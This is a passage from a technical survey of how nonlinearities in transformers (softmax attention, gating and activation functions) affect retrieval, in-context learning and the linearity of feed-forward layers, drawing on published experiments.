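The constant 1 makes this comparison unfair to linear attention. Without it, the 999 other tokens would get no weight and retrieval would be perfect, but only because their scores are exactly zero. If their scores were 1 or −1 at random and the values were unrelated vectors of length one, retrieval would be much worse. With raw scores as weights, the output would contain the match's value times 10, plus a random sum of the others with a length of about √999, or 32, so the noise would be three times as large as the signal. The exponential multiplies the match's value by 22,026 and each of the others by 2.7 or 0.37. The sum of the others then has a length of about 61, which makes the signal 360 times as large as the noise.

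Softmax divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so a token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores. The exact form of this division may matter little. When Mongaras and Larson replaced the sum with the length of the output vector, the loss matched that of softmax almost exactly. The match held with 2 billion parameters and, in the small model, with texts of 4,096 tokens, although they cut some of these runs short.

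Scores still compete under either division, because dividing a head's output by a positive number changes only its length. Its direction depends on the relative sizes of the exponentials, which neither division changes. For the same reason, a norm can't change the ratio between weights of 11 and 1. Replacing the exponential with the ReLU version while keeping the norm made the loss much worse. Dividing by the number of tokens instead of using the norm gave results similar to softmax, but made training unstable. It seems that the division mostly keeps the output at a reasonable size, and that the exponential makes the head selective.

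### Dispersion in long contexts

With a million tokens instead of a thousand, a score of 10 gives the match a softmax weight of only 0.02. To keep the weight at 0.957, the score must rise to 16.9. In general, the gap between the match's score and the other tokens' scores must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a transformer with fixed weights can't keep this up forever. If all n scores lie in a range of width δ, then every softmax weight satisfies

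e^(−δ)/n ≤ weight ≤ e^δ/n

With a finite vocabulary, the vectors entering the first layer come from a finite set. The feed-forward layers are continuous functions and attention only averages, so the vectors in later layers also stay within a region that doesn't grow with the length of the text. The attention scores therefore have a fixed range, and every attention weight must shrink towards zero as the text gets longer, which is called dispersion.

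The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens, but the same paper contains measurements of δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average across heads was 5.69 in Google's Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, with maximums of 14.78 and 32.74. A head with δ = 5.69 can give at most 7% of its weight to any one of 4,000 tokens. With δ = 14.78, the limit is 99.8%, or 72% in a text of a million tokens. The sharpest heads can therefore still focus on one token at these lengths, while an average head can't, even in a file of ordinary size.

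Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% for sets of 16, 89.7% for 128, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384. They propose an adaptive temperature, which sharpens the weights by dividing the scores by a smaller number when the weights are more spread out. This raised accuracy to 57.7% for sets of 1,024 and 14.0% for sets of 16,384. The gains are small partly because the largest item doesn't always have the highest score, and sharpening then puts more weight on the wrong item. The method worked better when they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with it on thirty algorithmic tasks, improving accuracy on nearly all of them. Even so, they call it ad hoc, and their theorem still applies to it.

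A simpler remedy, which they credit to Chiang and Cholak (2022) among others, is to multiply all scores by log n. A match whose original lead is δ then gets a weight of

n^δ / (n^δ + n − 1)

which tends to one whenever δ is greater than one. This too sharpens a wrong choice as readily as a right one. *SSA* (2025) describes the opposite failure to dispersion, in which large inputs make softmax put all its weight on one token whether or not that token is relevant.

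Sharp attention also makes softmax slow to compute. *Poly-Attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) recounts a result by Alman and Song about approximating softmax attention over n tokens. If the entries of the queries and keys grow more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can do it in nearly linear time. If they are even slightly larger, then under standard assumptions in complexity theory no algorithm can do much better than quadratic time. In that setting the score is an average of products of two entries, so the condition means that scores grow more slowly than log n. Scores that small can't single out one token among n, so the fast algorithm covers only attention that disperses as n grows.

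### Two tasks with a proven gap

Duranthon and colleagues turn the retrieval example into a learning problem. The input is a sequence of L random vectors, and the correct answer is a linear function of just one of them. In one version, the relevant vector is the one that points furthest in a hidden direction. The model is a single attention head without a feed-forward layer, and it uses one learned vector in place of a query. It has to learn the hidden direction and the linear function.

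Softmax attention can solve this task with no error at any length. For linear attention, the smallest mean squared error that they find is

1 − (1 + f(L)²)/L

where f(L) is the expected maximum of L standard normal random numbers. Always answering zero gives an error of 1. The error of linear attention is 0.66 for ten tokens, 0.93 for a hundred and 0.99 for a thousand, because f(L)² grows only about as fast as log L. The constant in 1 + score hardly matters here. Without it, the 1 in the numerator disappears and the error is slightly higher.

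This minimum covers only weights in which the directions for keys and values don't mix. Duranthon and colleagues argue that training from random weights stays near this set. They checked this numerically but haven't fully proved it. So, strictly, the formula describes the linear attention that training would probably find.

Duranthon and colleagues also tried a normalized version with softplus, log(1 + e^x), in place of the exponential. Its error was between those of linear and softmax attention, and it fell further behind softmax as L grew. Softplus grows only linearly for large scores, so the irrelevant tokens together outweigh the matching one. An S-shaped function without normalization also did worse than softmax, especially when sequences varied in length. So both the exponential and the normalization contribute to softmax's advantage, at least in this task. With limited training data,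 softmax is no longer optimal, but its test error was still lower than that of linear attention in every case they tried, all with three tokens.

Softmax doesn't always add expressiveness. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) shows this with infinitely long prompts of independent random tokens. If the tokens come from a single Gaussian distribution, the exponential weights only shift its mean by an amount proportional to the query, so the output is an affine function of the query, as it would be without the softmax.

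If the tokens come from several clusters, the softmax also determines how much each cluster counts for a given query, which helps remove noise. For example, suppose a number is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and z is that number plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear estimate of the number is 0.8z, while the best possible estimate is tanh(4z). When z is 0.8, the linear estimate is 0.64 and the best estimate is 0.997. Over all values of z, the linear estimate has a mean squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the best estimate.

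Gabet and colleagues prove the general version for two round clusters of equal width, with centres equally far from the origin. Two softmax heads can compute the optimal estimate exactly. Linear attention can't get arbitrarily close to it, however many heads or layers it has, because each layer is linear in the query when the context is fixed, and stacking linear maps gives another linear map. An infinite prompt from one distribution counts as a fixed context. When Gabet and colleagues trained two softmax heads in two dimensions, the error came close to the optimum.

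In an ordinary transformer, a feed-forward layer could learn a function like tanh(4z) without attention if the clusters were always the same. Softmax is more useful when the clusters differ between prompts. Gabet and colleagues show that softmax attention with skip connections can use the same weights to get the centres from each prompt and compute the optimal estimate for any such pair of clusters.

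### Recall in trained models

In both theoretical settings the tokens are independent random vectors, and in the retrieval task exactly one of them matters. Real text is usually easier, because a fact may appear several times, the model may have learned it in training, and many words are predictable from the few before them. This suggests that linear attention will do well on most text and poorly when the answer depends on one particular earlier token.

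The results of Shen and colleagues (2024), which Duranthon and colleagues reproduce, fit this. Shen and colleagues trained softmax transformers, two kinds of linear attention and a related recurrent model, at sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. All performed about equally well on perplexity and common-sense reasoning, but softmax was consistently better on needle-in-a-haystack tests, where a model must find one fact in a long unrelated text. Linear attention's weakness on these tests is one reason to mix softmax and linear layers in the same model.

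Associative recall is a smaller test. The model reads pairs such as A 2, B 8, C 4 and must then answer 8 when given B. State-space models, which also have a fixed-size memory, do well with one such question. They fall behind transformers with several, according to studies that Duranthon and colleagues cite. The memory argument predicts this, since a model that must be able to answer many questions can't discard most of the pairs.

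Softmax attention fails at some lookups too. Suppose a model is told that Sam lives in Toronto and that Toronto is in Canada. To answer which country Sam lives in, it has to use the result of one lookup, Toronto, as the query for another. Chakrabarti and colleagues report a proof that a single layer of softmax attention needs almost n heads to do this for tables of n entries. Their alternative, which scores groups of three or more tokens together, can do it with one head.

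### A gate between values and outputs

Softmax makes the attention pattern nonlinear, but what a head does with the tokens it attends to is still linear. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O act one after the other, so they merge into one matrix, W_O W_V, with a rank of at most d_k. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, insert a nonlinear step between them. If y_i is a head's weighted average at position i and x_i is the normalized input there, the head's new output is

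W_O (y_i ⊙ σ(W_g x_i))

Here W_g is a new learned matrix, and the sigmoid σ gives each entry of the average a factor between zero and one.

Qiu and colleagues tested this in models with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token. After 400 billion tokens of training, the gate had lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Using the same 201 million extra parameters for more query heads lowered it only to 5.953. A smaller gate with one factor per head, which adds 1.6 million parameters, reached 5.792. The gate gave 5.820 when placed directly after the value matrix but 6.017 after W_O, hardly better than no gate. This supports the idea that the nonlinearity has to come between the value matrix and W_O.

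Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to two causes, nonlinearity and sparsity. By sparsity they mean that most factors are close to zero, with an average of 0.116. To separate the two, they replaced the gate with other operations on the weighted average:

| Operation on the head's average | Nonlinear? | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 6.026 |
| SiLU | yes | 5.975 |
| Learned factors that don't depend on the input | no | 5.917 |
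| Sigmoid gate with factors between 0.5 and 1 | yes | 5.900 |
| Adding a linear map of x_i | no | 5.882 |
| RMSNorm | yes | 5.847 |
| Sigmoid gate | yes | 5.761 |

The split is less clean than the paper suggests. The paper attributes the improvement from fixed factors to nonlinearity, but multiplying by a constant is linear, and W_O could absorb the constants without changing the function. Fixed factors alone give 41% of the full improvement. Since they don't let the model represent anything new, the benefit must come from training, perhaps because the factors all start at 0.5. Adding a linear map of x_i gives 54%, more than the nonlinear gate with factors between 0.5 and 1.

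The evidence for sparsity is better. Allowing the factors to fall to zero, instead of stopping at 0.5, lowers perplexity from 5.900 to 5.761, about half of the total improvement. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant. In the model without gates, the first token of the text received 46.7% of all attention on average, a pattern known as an attention sink. Gating reduced this to 4.8%, presumably because a gate can switch off a head's output when nothing is relevant.

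The gate also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters failed to train without the gate but trained well with it. In a 28-layer model with the same number of parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity modestly, from 6.180 to 6.130. The difference was largest on long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without the gate on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended their range to 128,000 without much further training. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the other scored 31.7. They suspect that attention sinks adapt badly to the extension. The gate can't undo dispersion, because it acts on the average after the softmax has mixed the tokens.

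The gate makes attention harder to interpret, because freezing the attention pattern no longer leaves the same matrix for every text. The matrix is now W_O diag(g) W_V, where g changes from token to token, as in a feed-forward layer.

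## What the activation function in the feed-forward layer adds

An activation function acts on one number at a time, but the matrix before it can make that number a sum of several features. The function's shape determines how those features interact. With ReLU, one feature can switch another's effect on or off. A curved function such as GELU can also multiply two features.

### Switching between linear maps

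On any one input, each ReLU in a feed-forward layer is either on or off, and the layer acts as an affine map made from the units that are on. A unit changes state where its own input crosses zero. With two input features, this boundary is a line. Ten units give ten lines, which can divide the plane into as many as 56 regions, each with its own affine map. These maps are closely related, because crossing one line adds or removes only that unit's contribution.

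Switching is enough for features that are either present or absent. If a is 1 when a text is in French and b is 1 when it is about cooking, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, the same as the product ab.

The product ab and ReLU(a + b − 1) can give different results when features vary in strength. Suppose a measures the strength of an adverb, with 0.5 for "slightly" and 2 for "utterly", and b measures how negative the adjective after it is, with 3 for "terrible". The product is 1.5 for "slightly terrible" and 6 for "utterly terrible". The ReLU gives 2.5 and 4, because above its threshold it adds the two strengths instead of multiplying them.

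### How GELU multiplies

Near zero, GELU has the series

GELU(z) = z/2 + z²/√(2π) − z⁴/(6√(2π)) + …

The squared term is the useful one, because (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy. If we apply GELU to x + y, to x and to y, and subtract the last two results from the first, the z/2 terms cancel and mostly a multiple of xy remains:

√(π/2) · (GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y)) ≈ xy

For x = y = 0.1, GELU(0.2) is 0.11585 and GELU(0.1) is 0.05398, so the formula gives 0.0099. The true product is 0.01.

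The formula comes from *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022). The derivation misprints the coefficient of z² as √(2/π), twice the correct value of 1/√(2π). With that coefficient, the formula would return 2xy, but the next line uses the right constant, so the result stands. The formula is also slightly more accurate than the paper claims. Its error is fourth order rather than third, because GELU's series has no cubic term.

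The approximation is accurate only for small inputs. For x = y = 0.5 it gives 0.19 instead of 0.25, and for x = y = 1 it gives 0.34 instead of 1. A network can handle larger inputs by dividing them by a constant N and multiplying the output by N². With N = 10, it gives 0.988 for x = y = 1.

A larger N makes the formula more accurate but requires more numerical precision. With N = 100, the formula recovers the product from a difference of about 0.00008. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are 0.00006 apart, so rounding could make the result useless.

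The same method works for any smooth function whose Taylor series has a squared term. For SiLU, the constant in front is 2 instead of √(π/2). The series for tanh at zero has no squared term, so Akyürek and colleagues use six tanh units. Using a bias to shift the inputs away from zero would be simpler, because tanh is curved everywhere else and three units are enough there.

Rescaling a ReLU's input can't produce a smooth approximation of z², because shrinking the input only shrinks the output by the same factor and leaves the kink at zero. ReLUs can only approximate z² with straight segments. Akyürek and colleagues give an example with six ReLUs for z between −0.1 and 0.1, but at z = 0.1 it returns 0.0081 instead of 0.01. Interpolating z² between −1 and 1 to within 0.0001 takes about a hundred ReLUs.

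A SwiGLU layer multiplies more directly. Since SiLU(u) − SiLU(−u) = u for every u, two of its hidden units can compute

SiLU(u) · v − SiLU(−u) · v = uv

This is exact at any scale. A single unit also approximates the product when u is large and positive, and its output is close to zero when u is large and negative, so it can both switch and multiply.

GELU's effect depends on the weights around it. It multiplies when its inputs are close to zero and switches like a ReLU when they are large in magnitude. With a bias of 5 it is nearly linear, because GELU(5 + x) − 5 differs from x by less than 0.0002 for any x between −1 and 1. We therefore can't tell which of these behaviors a trained model uses just from knowing that a layer contains GELUs.

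### Learning a nonlinear function from a prompt

Akyürek and colleagues needed multiplication to explain in-context learning. The model receives pairs of the form (x, f(x)) in its prompt and has to predict f for a new x, with no change to its weights. They proved that a transformer can do this for linear functions by running gradient descent inside its activations. To learn from one example, the model has to shift its current estimate w by a multiple of

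(w · x − y) x

which is a product of two quantities that depend on the prompt. In their construction, attention only copies numbers from one position to another, and GELU does the multiplying.

This proves that suitable weights exist. They also trained 16-layer transformers on problems with eight input variables, and the predictions closely matched those of ordinary least squares. That doesn't show that the trained models multiply with GELU, because attention can multiply too. A single layer of linear attention can output

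ŷ = (1/n) Σ_i (x · Γx_i) y_i

where x is the new input, the pairs (x_i, y_i) are the n examples, and Γ is a matrix of learned weights. This is the prediction after one step of gradient descent from w = 0, and it needs no feed-forward layer.

*On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* proves that a stack of linear attention layers, however deep, can't predict better on average than the best affine function of the new input, even when the target function is nonlinear.

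The proof resembles Gabet and colleagues' argument about linear attention. In this setup no position attends to the new input x, so the examples act as a fixed context and every layer is linear in x. The network can be a polynomial of very high degree, but only the examples are raised to high powers.

If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, the best affine prediction of f(x) = x₁x₂ is 0 for every input, with a mean squared error of 1. No amount of linear attention can reduce this error.

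The theorem assumes that nothing attends to the new input. In an ordinary language model, a token also attends to itself, which produced the x₂³ term in the two-token example of linear attention. This gives the model some nonlinear terms in x, but they are mixed with a sum over all the other tokens.

A bilinear feed-forward layer before the attention removes the limit for quadratic functions. It computes all squares and pairwise products of the input variables. A quadratic target is linear in these features, so linear attention can do its regression on them. The error then falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

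The price is width. With d input variables there are (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 features, counting the constant and the variables themselves. That makes 15 for four variables and 131,841 for 512. If a model with one feed-forward layer and one linear attention layer has room for fewer, each missing feature adds at least 1 to the mean squared error, whatever the activation function. (For the random quadratic functions of four variables in the paper, always answering zero gives an average error of 23, and the best affine prediction gives 14.)

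Using more layers avoids this. One feed-forward layer computes the products of x₁ with every variable, and the next attention layer updates only the coefficients of those products. The following feed-forward layer overwrites the products of x₁ with those of x₂, and so on. This needs only 2d + 1 dimensions, or nine for four variables. Later layers can also multiply earlier products by another variable, which gives cubic and higher terms.

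In experiments with prompts of 200 examples, six layers of linear attention did far worse than models that alternated bilinear and attention layers, even those with only four layers in total. The alternating models also learned quadratics of four variables with 12 dimensions, fewer than the 15 features. On cubic functions, a variant whose bilinear layers could read only the original inputs, not earlier products, did much worse than the full model. This supports the idea that the full model builds cubic terms in stages.

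All these models used linear attention, so the results don't show that softmax attention needs feed-forward layers for the same tasks. The exponential in softmax has a squared term in its Taylor series, and softmax heads can compute nonlinear functions of the query, as Gabet and colleagues showed with tanh(4z).

### Replacing the activation in trained models

In a full transformer, softmax, normalization and activation functions can partly stand in for each other. Researchers test what each one contributes by removing or replacing it and retraining the model.

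Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, did this with a small transformer for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. Their model has only four layers but applies them repeatedly to refine its answer. It also has a short convolution in the feed-forward layer, which mixes each position with its neighbour and passes the result through another activation function. These are the percentages of puzzles that the model solved with one attempt and with a thousand:

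| Change | One attempt | A thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.75 | 85.13 |
| No short convolution | 45.25 | 78.25 |
| SwiGLU replaced by SiLU | 29.75 | 54.50 |
| SiLU replaced by ReLU | 28.63 | 54.88 |
| No attention softmax | 2.00 | 15.00 |

The changes are probably cumulative. Gao and colleagues write that they removed components "progressively", and replacing SiLU with ReLU follows naturally from the row before. However, they don't confirm this for each row, and whether the changes are cumulative affects how much each component seems to matter. If they are, removing the gate lost 15.5 points and removing the softmax lost 26.6. If each row is instead a single change to the full model, the losses are 24 and almost 52 points.

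They used the same settings for all runs, which is a problem for the last row because settings that suit softmax attention may fail without it. In another experiment by Gao and colleagues, an ordinary 16-layer transformer with softmax solved 0% of the puzzles at the first attempt, while a narrower 32-layer model with the same number of parameters solved 23.75%. A score near zero can therefore come from bad training, so we can't infer from the 2% what the softmax lets the model represent.

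The middle rows are easier to interpret. Replacing SiLU with ReLU hardly mattered. ReLU scored about one point lower with a single attempt and slightly higher with a thousand. Removing the gate mattered much more, though some of that loss could be due to size, because the ungated model has fewer matrices and is smaller unless its hidden layer is wider.

Shazeer's 2020 comparison, which kept the number of parameters equal, shows the same pattern in language modelling. Without a gate, the choice of activation function made almost no difference, with losses of 1.677 for ReLU, 1.679 for GELU and 1.683 for SiLU. Adding a gate lowered these to 1.645, 1.633 and 1.636. The bilinear layer, which has a gate but no activation function, reached 1.648, so the multiplication alone gave about 70% of the improvement from ReLU to SwiGLU, the gated SiLU layer.

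None of these experiments separates the activation function from the matrices around it. Gerber (2025), in *Attention Is Not All You Need* (not the paper by Dong and colleagues with the same title), kept the GELU and varied the number of matrices. He trained models on book text and on Wikipedia. The standard model had 24 blocks and 323 million parameters. For the comparisons below, he changed the width or the number of blocks in the other models to keep them at about the same size. On Wikipedia text, the results were:

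| Matrices per feed-forward layer | Blocks | Width | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,024 | 2.987 | 19.8 |
| 2 (standard) | 24 | 1,024 | 3.001 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 24 | 1,568 | 3.077 | 21.7 |
| 0 | 24 | 1,728 | 3.333 | 28.0 |
| 0 | 72 | 1,024 | 3.506 | 33.3 |

With no matrices, the layer applies GELU directly to each coordinate of its input. The model still has plenty of nonlinearity, but the layer can't learn which combinations of features to apply it to. Adding one matrix before the GELU lowered the loss by 0.256, and adding the second lowered it by only another 0.076. Tripling the number of blocks without matrices, and so the number of GELU steps, made the result worse. The improvement evidently comes from learning what to feed into the activation function.

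The advantage of three matrices over two is not statistically significant on Wikipedia text, but it is on books. Gerber trained each model only once on each dataset. He also had to change his settings to get the models with fewer matrices to train properly. His original settings, which were ReLU, a higher learning rate and a different initialization, had worked for the standard model, but gradients vanished in the others. Since he changed all three at once, we can't tell whether ReLU caused the problem.

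### Does the shape of the function matter?

ReLU, GELU and SiLU have similar shapes, so swapping one for another doesn't test very different functions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces GELU in a GPT-2-style model with a curve made of straight segments between points that are adjusted during training. The curve can become a step, a sine wave or almost any other shape.

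To keep the curve from adapting to one set of weights, they trained several models in parallel with a shared curve and fitted the curve on data they didn't use to train the weights. Then they froze the curve and trained new models from scratch, using it as a fixed activation function, like GELU in an ordinary transformer.

The activation function's shape mattered a great deal on small algorithmic tasks. Models whose activation functions were learned picked up four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast, and their results varied less between random seeds. On nested arithmetic, the GELU model fitted its training data perfectly but still made errors on new examples, and the learned function improved accuracy there. However, a function learned for one task often did worse than GELU on another.

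An activation function with a special shape can make a problem such as XOR easier to solve. If φ rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1 and falls back to 0 at z = 2, the single unit φ(a + b) computes the XOR of a and b, whereas ReLU needs two units. A wider ReLU layer can represent the same function, so the benefit of such a shape is that the solution takes fewer units and is easier to find in training.

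The gains were much smaller on language. Teney and colleagues trained models of twelve sizes on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. The learned functions raised next-token accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points at nine sizes and lowered it by 0.1 at one. The other two, both among the three widest, gained more than two points. The gains shrank as training went on, which suggests that the functions mainly helped the models learn faster. The runs lasted only 3,000 steps, so more training might have closed most of the gap.

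The learned curves resembled short bursts of a sine wave, rising and falling several times, and looked nothing like GELU. They performed about as well as GELU, which is good evidence that language modelling doesn't depend on GELU's particular shape. Shape still matters, though, because the results always got worse when Teney and colleagues made the learned curves more regular or symmetric. Gains were somewhat larger on computer code than on English, and functions learned on one language or code dataset worked about equally well on the others.

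A learned activation function improved gated layers, where it replaced the SiLU, about as much as it improved ordinary ones. So the gate and the shape of the function seem to help partly independently, at least in models this small.

Teney and colleagues also tried to learn the nonlinearity in attention, but the results only matched softmax or fell short of it. They attribute this to difficult optimization. Their formula may be another cause, because it applies the learned function to queries and keys separately and then takes the dot product. This is a form of linear attention, with the same limit on the rank of the score matrix, and no choice of curve can turn it into softmax. In a further test, they used a formula that could match softmax exactly and started training from softmax. Training barely changed the function, so softmax may be close to a local optimum. GELU isn't a local optimum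 by the same test, because training changed a curve that started as a GELU and the models did slightly better, though not as well as with curves learned from scratch.

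## How much of a trained transformer's feed-forward computation is nonlinear

In the experiments on activation functions and gates, researchers trained a new model for every change they tested. Another approach is to test how well a linear map can replace a feed-forward layer in a model that is already trained. Researchers have used three measures for this, and the results can differ greatly for the same layer.

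The first measure is how close the residual stream after a block is to a linear function of the residual stream before it. The second covers only the feed-forward layer and is the share of the variance in its outputs that the best affine map of its inputs explains. The third is how much perplexity rises when that affine map (a linear surrogate) replaces the layer.

Suppose a layer adds a vector a tenth as long as the residual stream, and the best affine map explains 20% of that vector's variance. The unexplained part is then 80% of 1% of the stream's variance, so the first measure is above 0.99 and the second is 0.2. The third could take almost any value, because it depends on whether later layers use the part that the map gets wrong.

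### The "secretly linear" result

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, applied the first measure to models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. Let the rows of X be the token vectors that enter a block and the rows of Y the vectors that leave it, after subtracting the average vector from each set. With both matrices scaled so that their squared entries sum to one, the score is

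1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

where A can be any d × d matrix. The scores were close to 1 in every model, at about 0.99.

Most of this comes from the residual stream. A block outputs X plus whatever it adds, so if A is the identity matrix, XA already reproduces everything except the addition. If the addition is unrelated to X and r times as long, the score is

1/(1 + r²)

With r = 0.1 this is 0.99, even if the block adds nothing but random noise.

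Razzhigaev and colleagues saw this problem. They report that blocks add vectors that are short compared with the stream, and that the score falls significantly when they subtract the incoming stream from Y. Small additions can build up. If each of 32 blocks adds an unrelated vector with 1% of the stream's current variance, the additions make up about 27% of the final variance.

One of their training experiments separates the two things the score mixes. They added a penalty that pushed the vectors at successive layers to point in similar directions. The stream then changed direction less from block to block, but what the blocks added became less linear. A 650-million-parameter model's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 43.3 to 46.1.

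*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) reports that two models that take both images and text are also almost perfectly linear by the same score. But the text score used only 1,563 tokens, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a linear map with 4,096 inputs can usually fit that many points exactly, whatever the block does. The image score avoids this problem because it used 21,964 tokens.

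Their formula for the score without the residual stream has a different flaw, which is that it replaces Y with Y − X but doesn't rescale the difference. Since A can be any matrix, adding the identity to it gives the original formula, so the two published formulas always produce the same score.

### How much variance a linear map explains

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, leaves the residual stream out by looking only at what goes into the feed-forward layer and what comes out. Whipp's measure, linear recoverability, is

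R² = 1 − Σ‖y − (Wx + b)‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

where x is the layer's input at one token, y is its output and ȳ is the average output. A perfectly linear layer scores 1, and a map that does no better than always answering ȳ scores 0. Whipp fitted W and b by least squares to Wikipedia text and calculated R² on tokens that the fit hadn't used.

The survey covers every block of three small models. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both have GELU layers, and llama-160m has SwiGLU.

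| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

One feed-forward layer in GPT-2 looks almost exactly linear, but a linear map barely captures the one six blocks later. Pythia-160m has the same width, number of blocks and activation function as GPT-2, but the pattern of linearity across its layers is quite different. Whipp concludes that linear recoverability is "learned, not architectural".

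The comparison shows that size and activation function alone don't determine how much of the feed-forward computation is nonlinear. But the two models also differ in how they encode positions, how they connect attention to the feed-forward layer, and how they were trained. Training one architecture several times from different random weights would be a better test.

The general shape of each profile seems reliable. When Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, the values correlated with the originals at 0.95 or higher. Individual values are less certain. Block 10 of GPT-2 scores 0.67 in the table, 0.74 in a run with more tokens, and 0.43 on average when Whipp split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn.

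Whipp solves for W and b exactly, because training a linear layer in the usual way can be so slow that stopping early makes the block look more nonlinear than it is. On block 1 of GPT-2, a trained linear layer had reached an R² of only 0.25 after 3,000 steps and needed about 50,000 to catch up with the exact solution's 0.95. Training is slow because the inputs vary about 30 million times as much in some directions as in others, so a step size that is safe for the directions with the most variation makes hardly any progress in those with the least.

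R² also gives more weight to outputs that vary more. Block 2 of GPT-2 scores 0.996 overall, but the median R² of its 768 individual outputs is 0.16. If R² averages about 0.16 outside one dominant direction, that direction must carry about 99.5% of the variance. Block 0 of Pythia-160m has a lower overall score, 0.92, but its median output scores 0.89, so a linear fit works well for many more of its outputs.

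### What the linear map leaves out

Whipp then tested whether products of features could explain the remainder. He kept the best linear map fixed and trained a small bilinear layer with 16 hidden units alongside it. The median gain in R² was less than 0.01, and the largest was 0.126, in block 2 of Pythia-160m. The gains weren't larger in blocks that were more nonlinear. In GPT-2's most nonlinear blocks, where the linear map left more than 70% of the variance unexplained, the products added at most 0.008 to R².

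That rules out a handful of products, but perhaps not a large number. A feed-forward layer in llama-160m contains 3,072 gated products, so 16 may be too few. In a control experiment, Whipp fitted a GELU layer with a quarter of the original's hidden units to block 10 of GPT-2. This raised R² only from 0.74 to 0.77, even though the smaller layer is the same kind of function as the original. The missing computation is probably spread over many units.

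Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the part of GPT-2 Small's feed-forward output that a linear fit missed. He used the tokens on which the layer departed most from its linear fit and reduced the inputs to their 50 main directions. The polynomials explained at most 6% of what the linear fit missed in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Balogh infers that the layers switch between cases instead of following a smooth curve.

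The results for higher degrees are weak evidence, though, because the test had only about 10,000 tokens, while a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms and a full polynomial of degree 7 has 264 million. The quadratic, with 1,326 terms, was a fairer test, and it also failed.

Polynomials can fit simpler networks well. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) reports that quadratics explain well over 95% of the output variance of networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. So the poor fits in GPT-2 don't generalize to all layers with activation functions.

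### Putting the linear map into the model

Balogh's surrogates use ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. With inputs X and outputs Y from 10,000 tokens, both centred, the surrogate's matrix is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, with λ = 0.01

The penalty keeps the solution stable when the inputs hardly vary in some directions. He replaced one feed-forward layer at a time and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text:

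| Model | Cheapest layer | Costliest layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

The GPT-2 Medium row leaves out the first layer, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. He tested only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models. The worst case is replacing the first layer of Pythia-2.8B, which raises perplexity from 17.7 to about 109. Replacing any one of that model's layers 7 to 15 raises perplexity by less than 4%.

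Balogh suggests that Pythia loses more performance than GPT-2 when linearized because Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel. In GPT-2, attention gathers information from other tokens before the feed-forward layer gets its input. The parallel design can't be the whole explanation, because llama-160m runs the two in sequence like GPT-2, and Whipp found that replacing its first feed-forward layer nearly triples perplexity.

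Balogh and Whipp both tested Pythia-160M, and their results agree only in part. Both found that replacing block 2's feed-forward layer with a linear map raised perplexity sharply, by 118% in Balogh's test and by 56 points in Whipp's. For block 0, Balogh reports an increase of 16.9%, or about 8 points, but Whipp reports 52 points. They used different text samples and fitted their maps slightly differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

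### Why a nonlinear layer can be cheap to replace

Whipp's figures show how loosely explained variance and perplexity are connected:

| Block | R² | Rise in perplexity |
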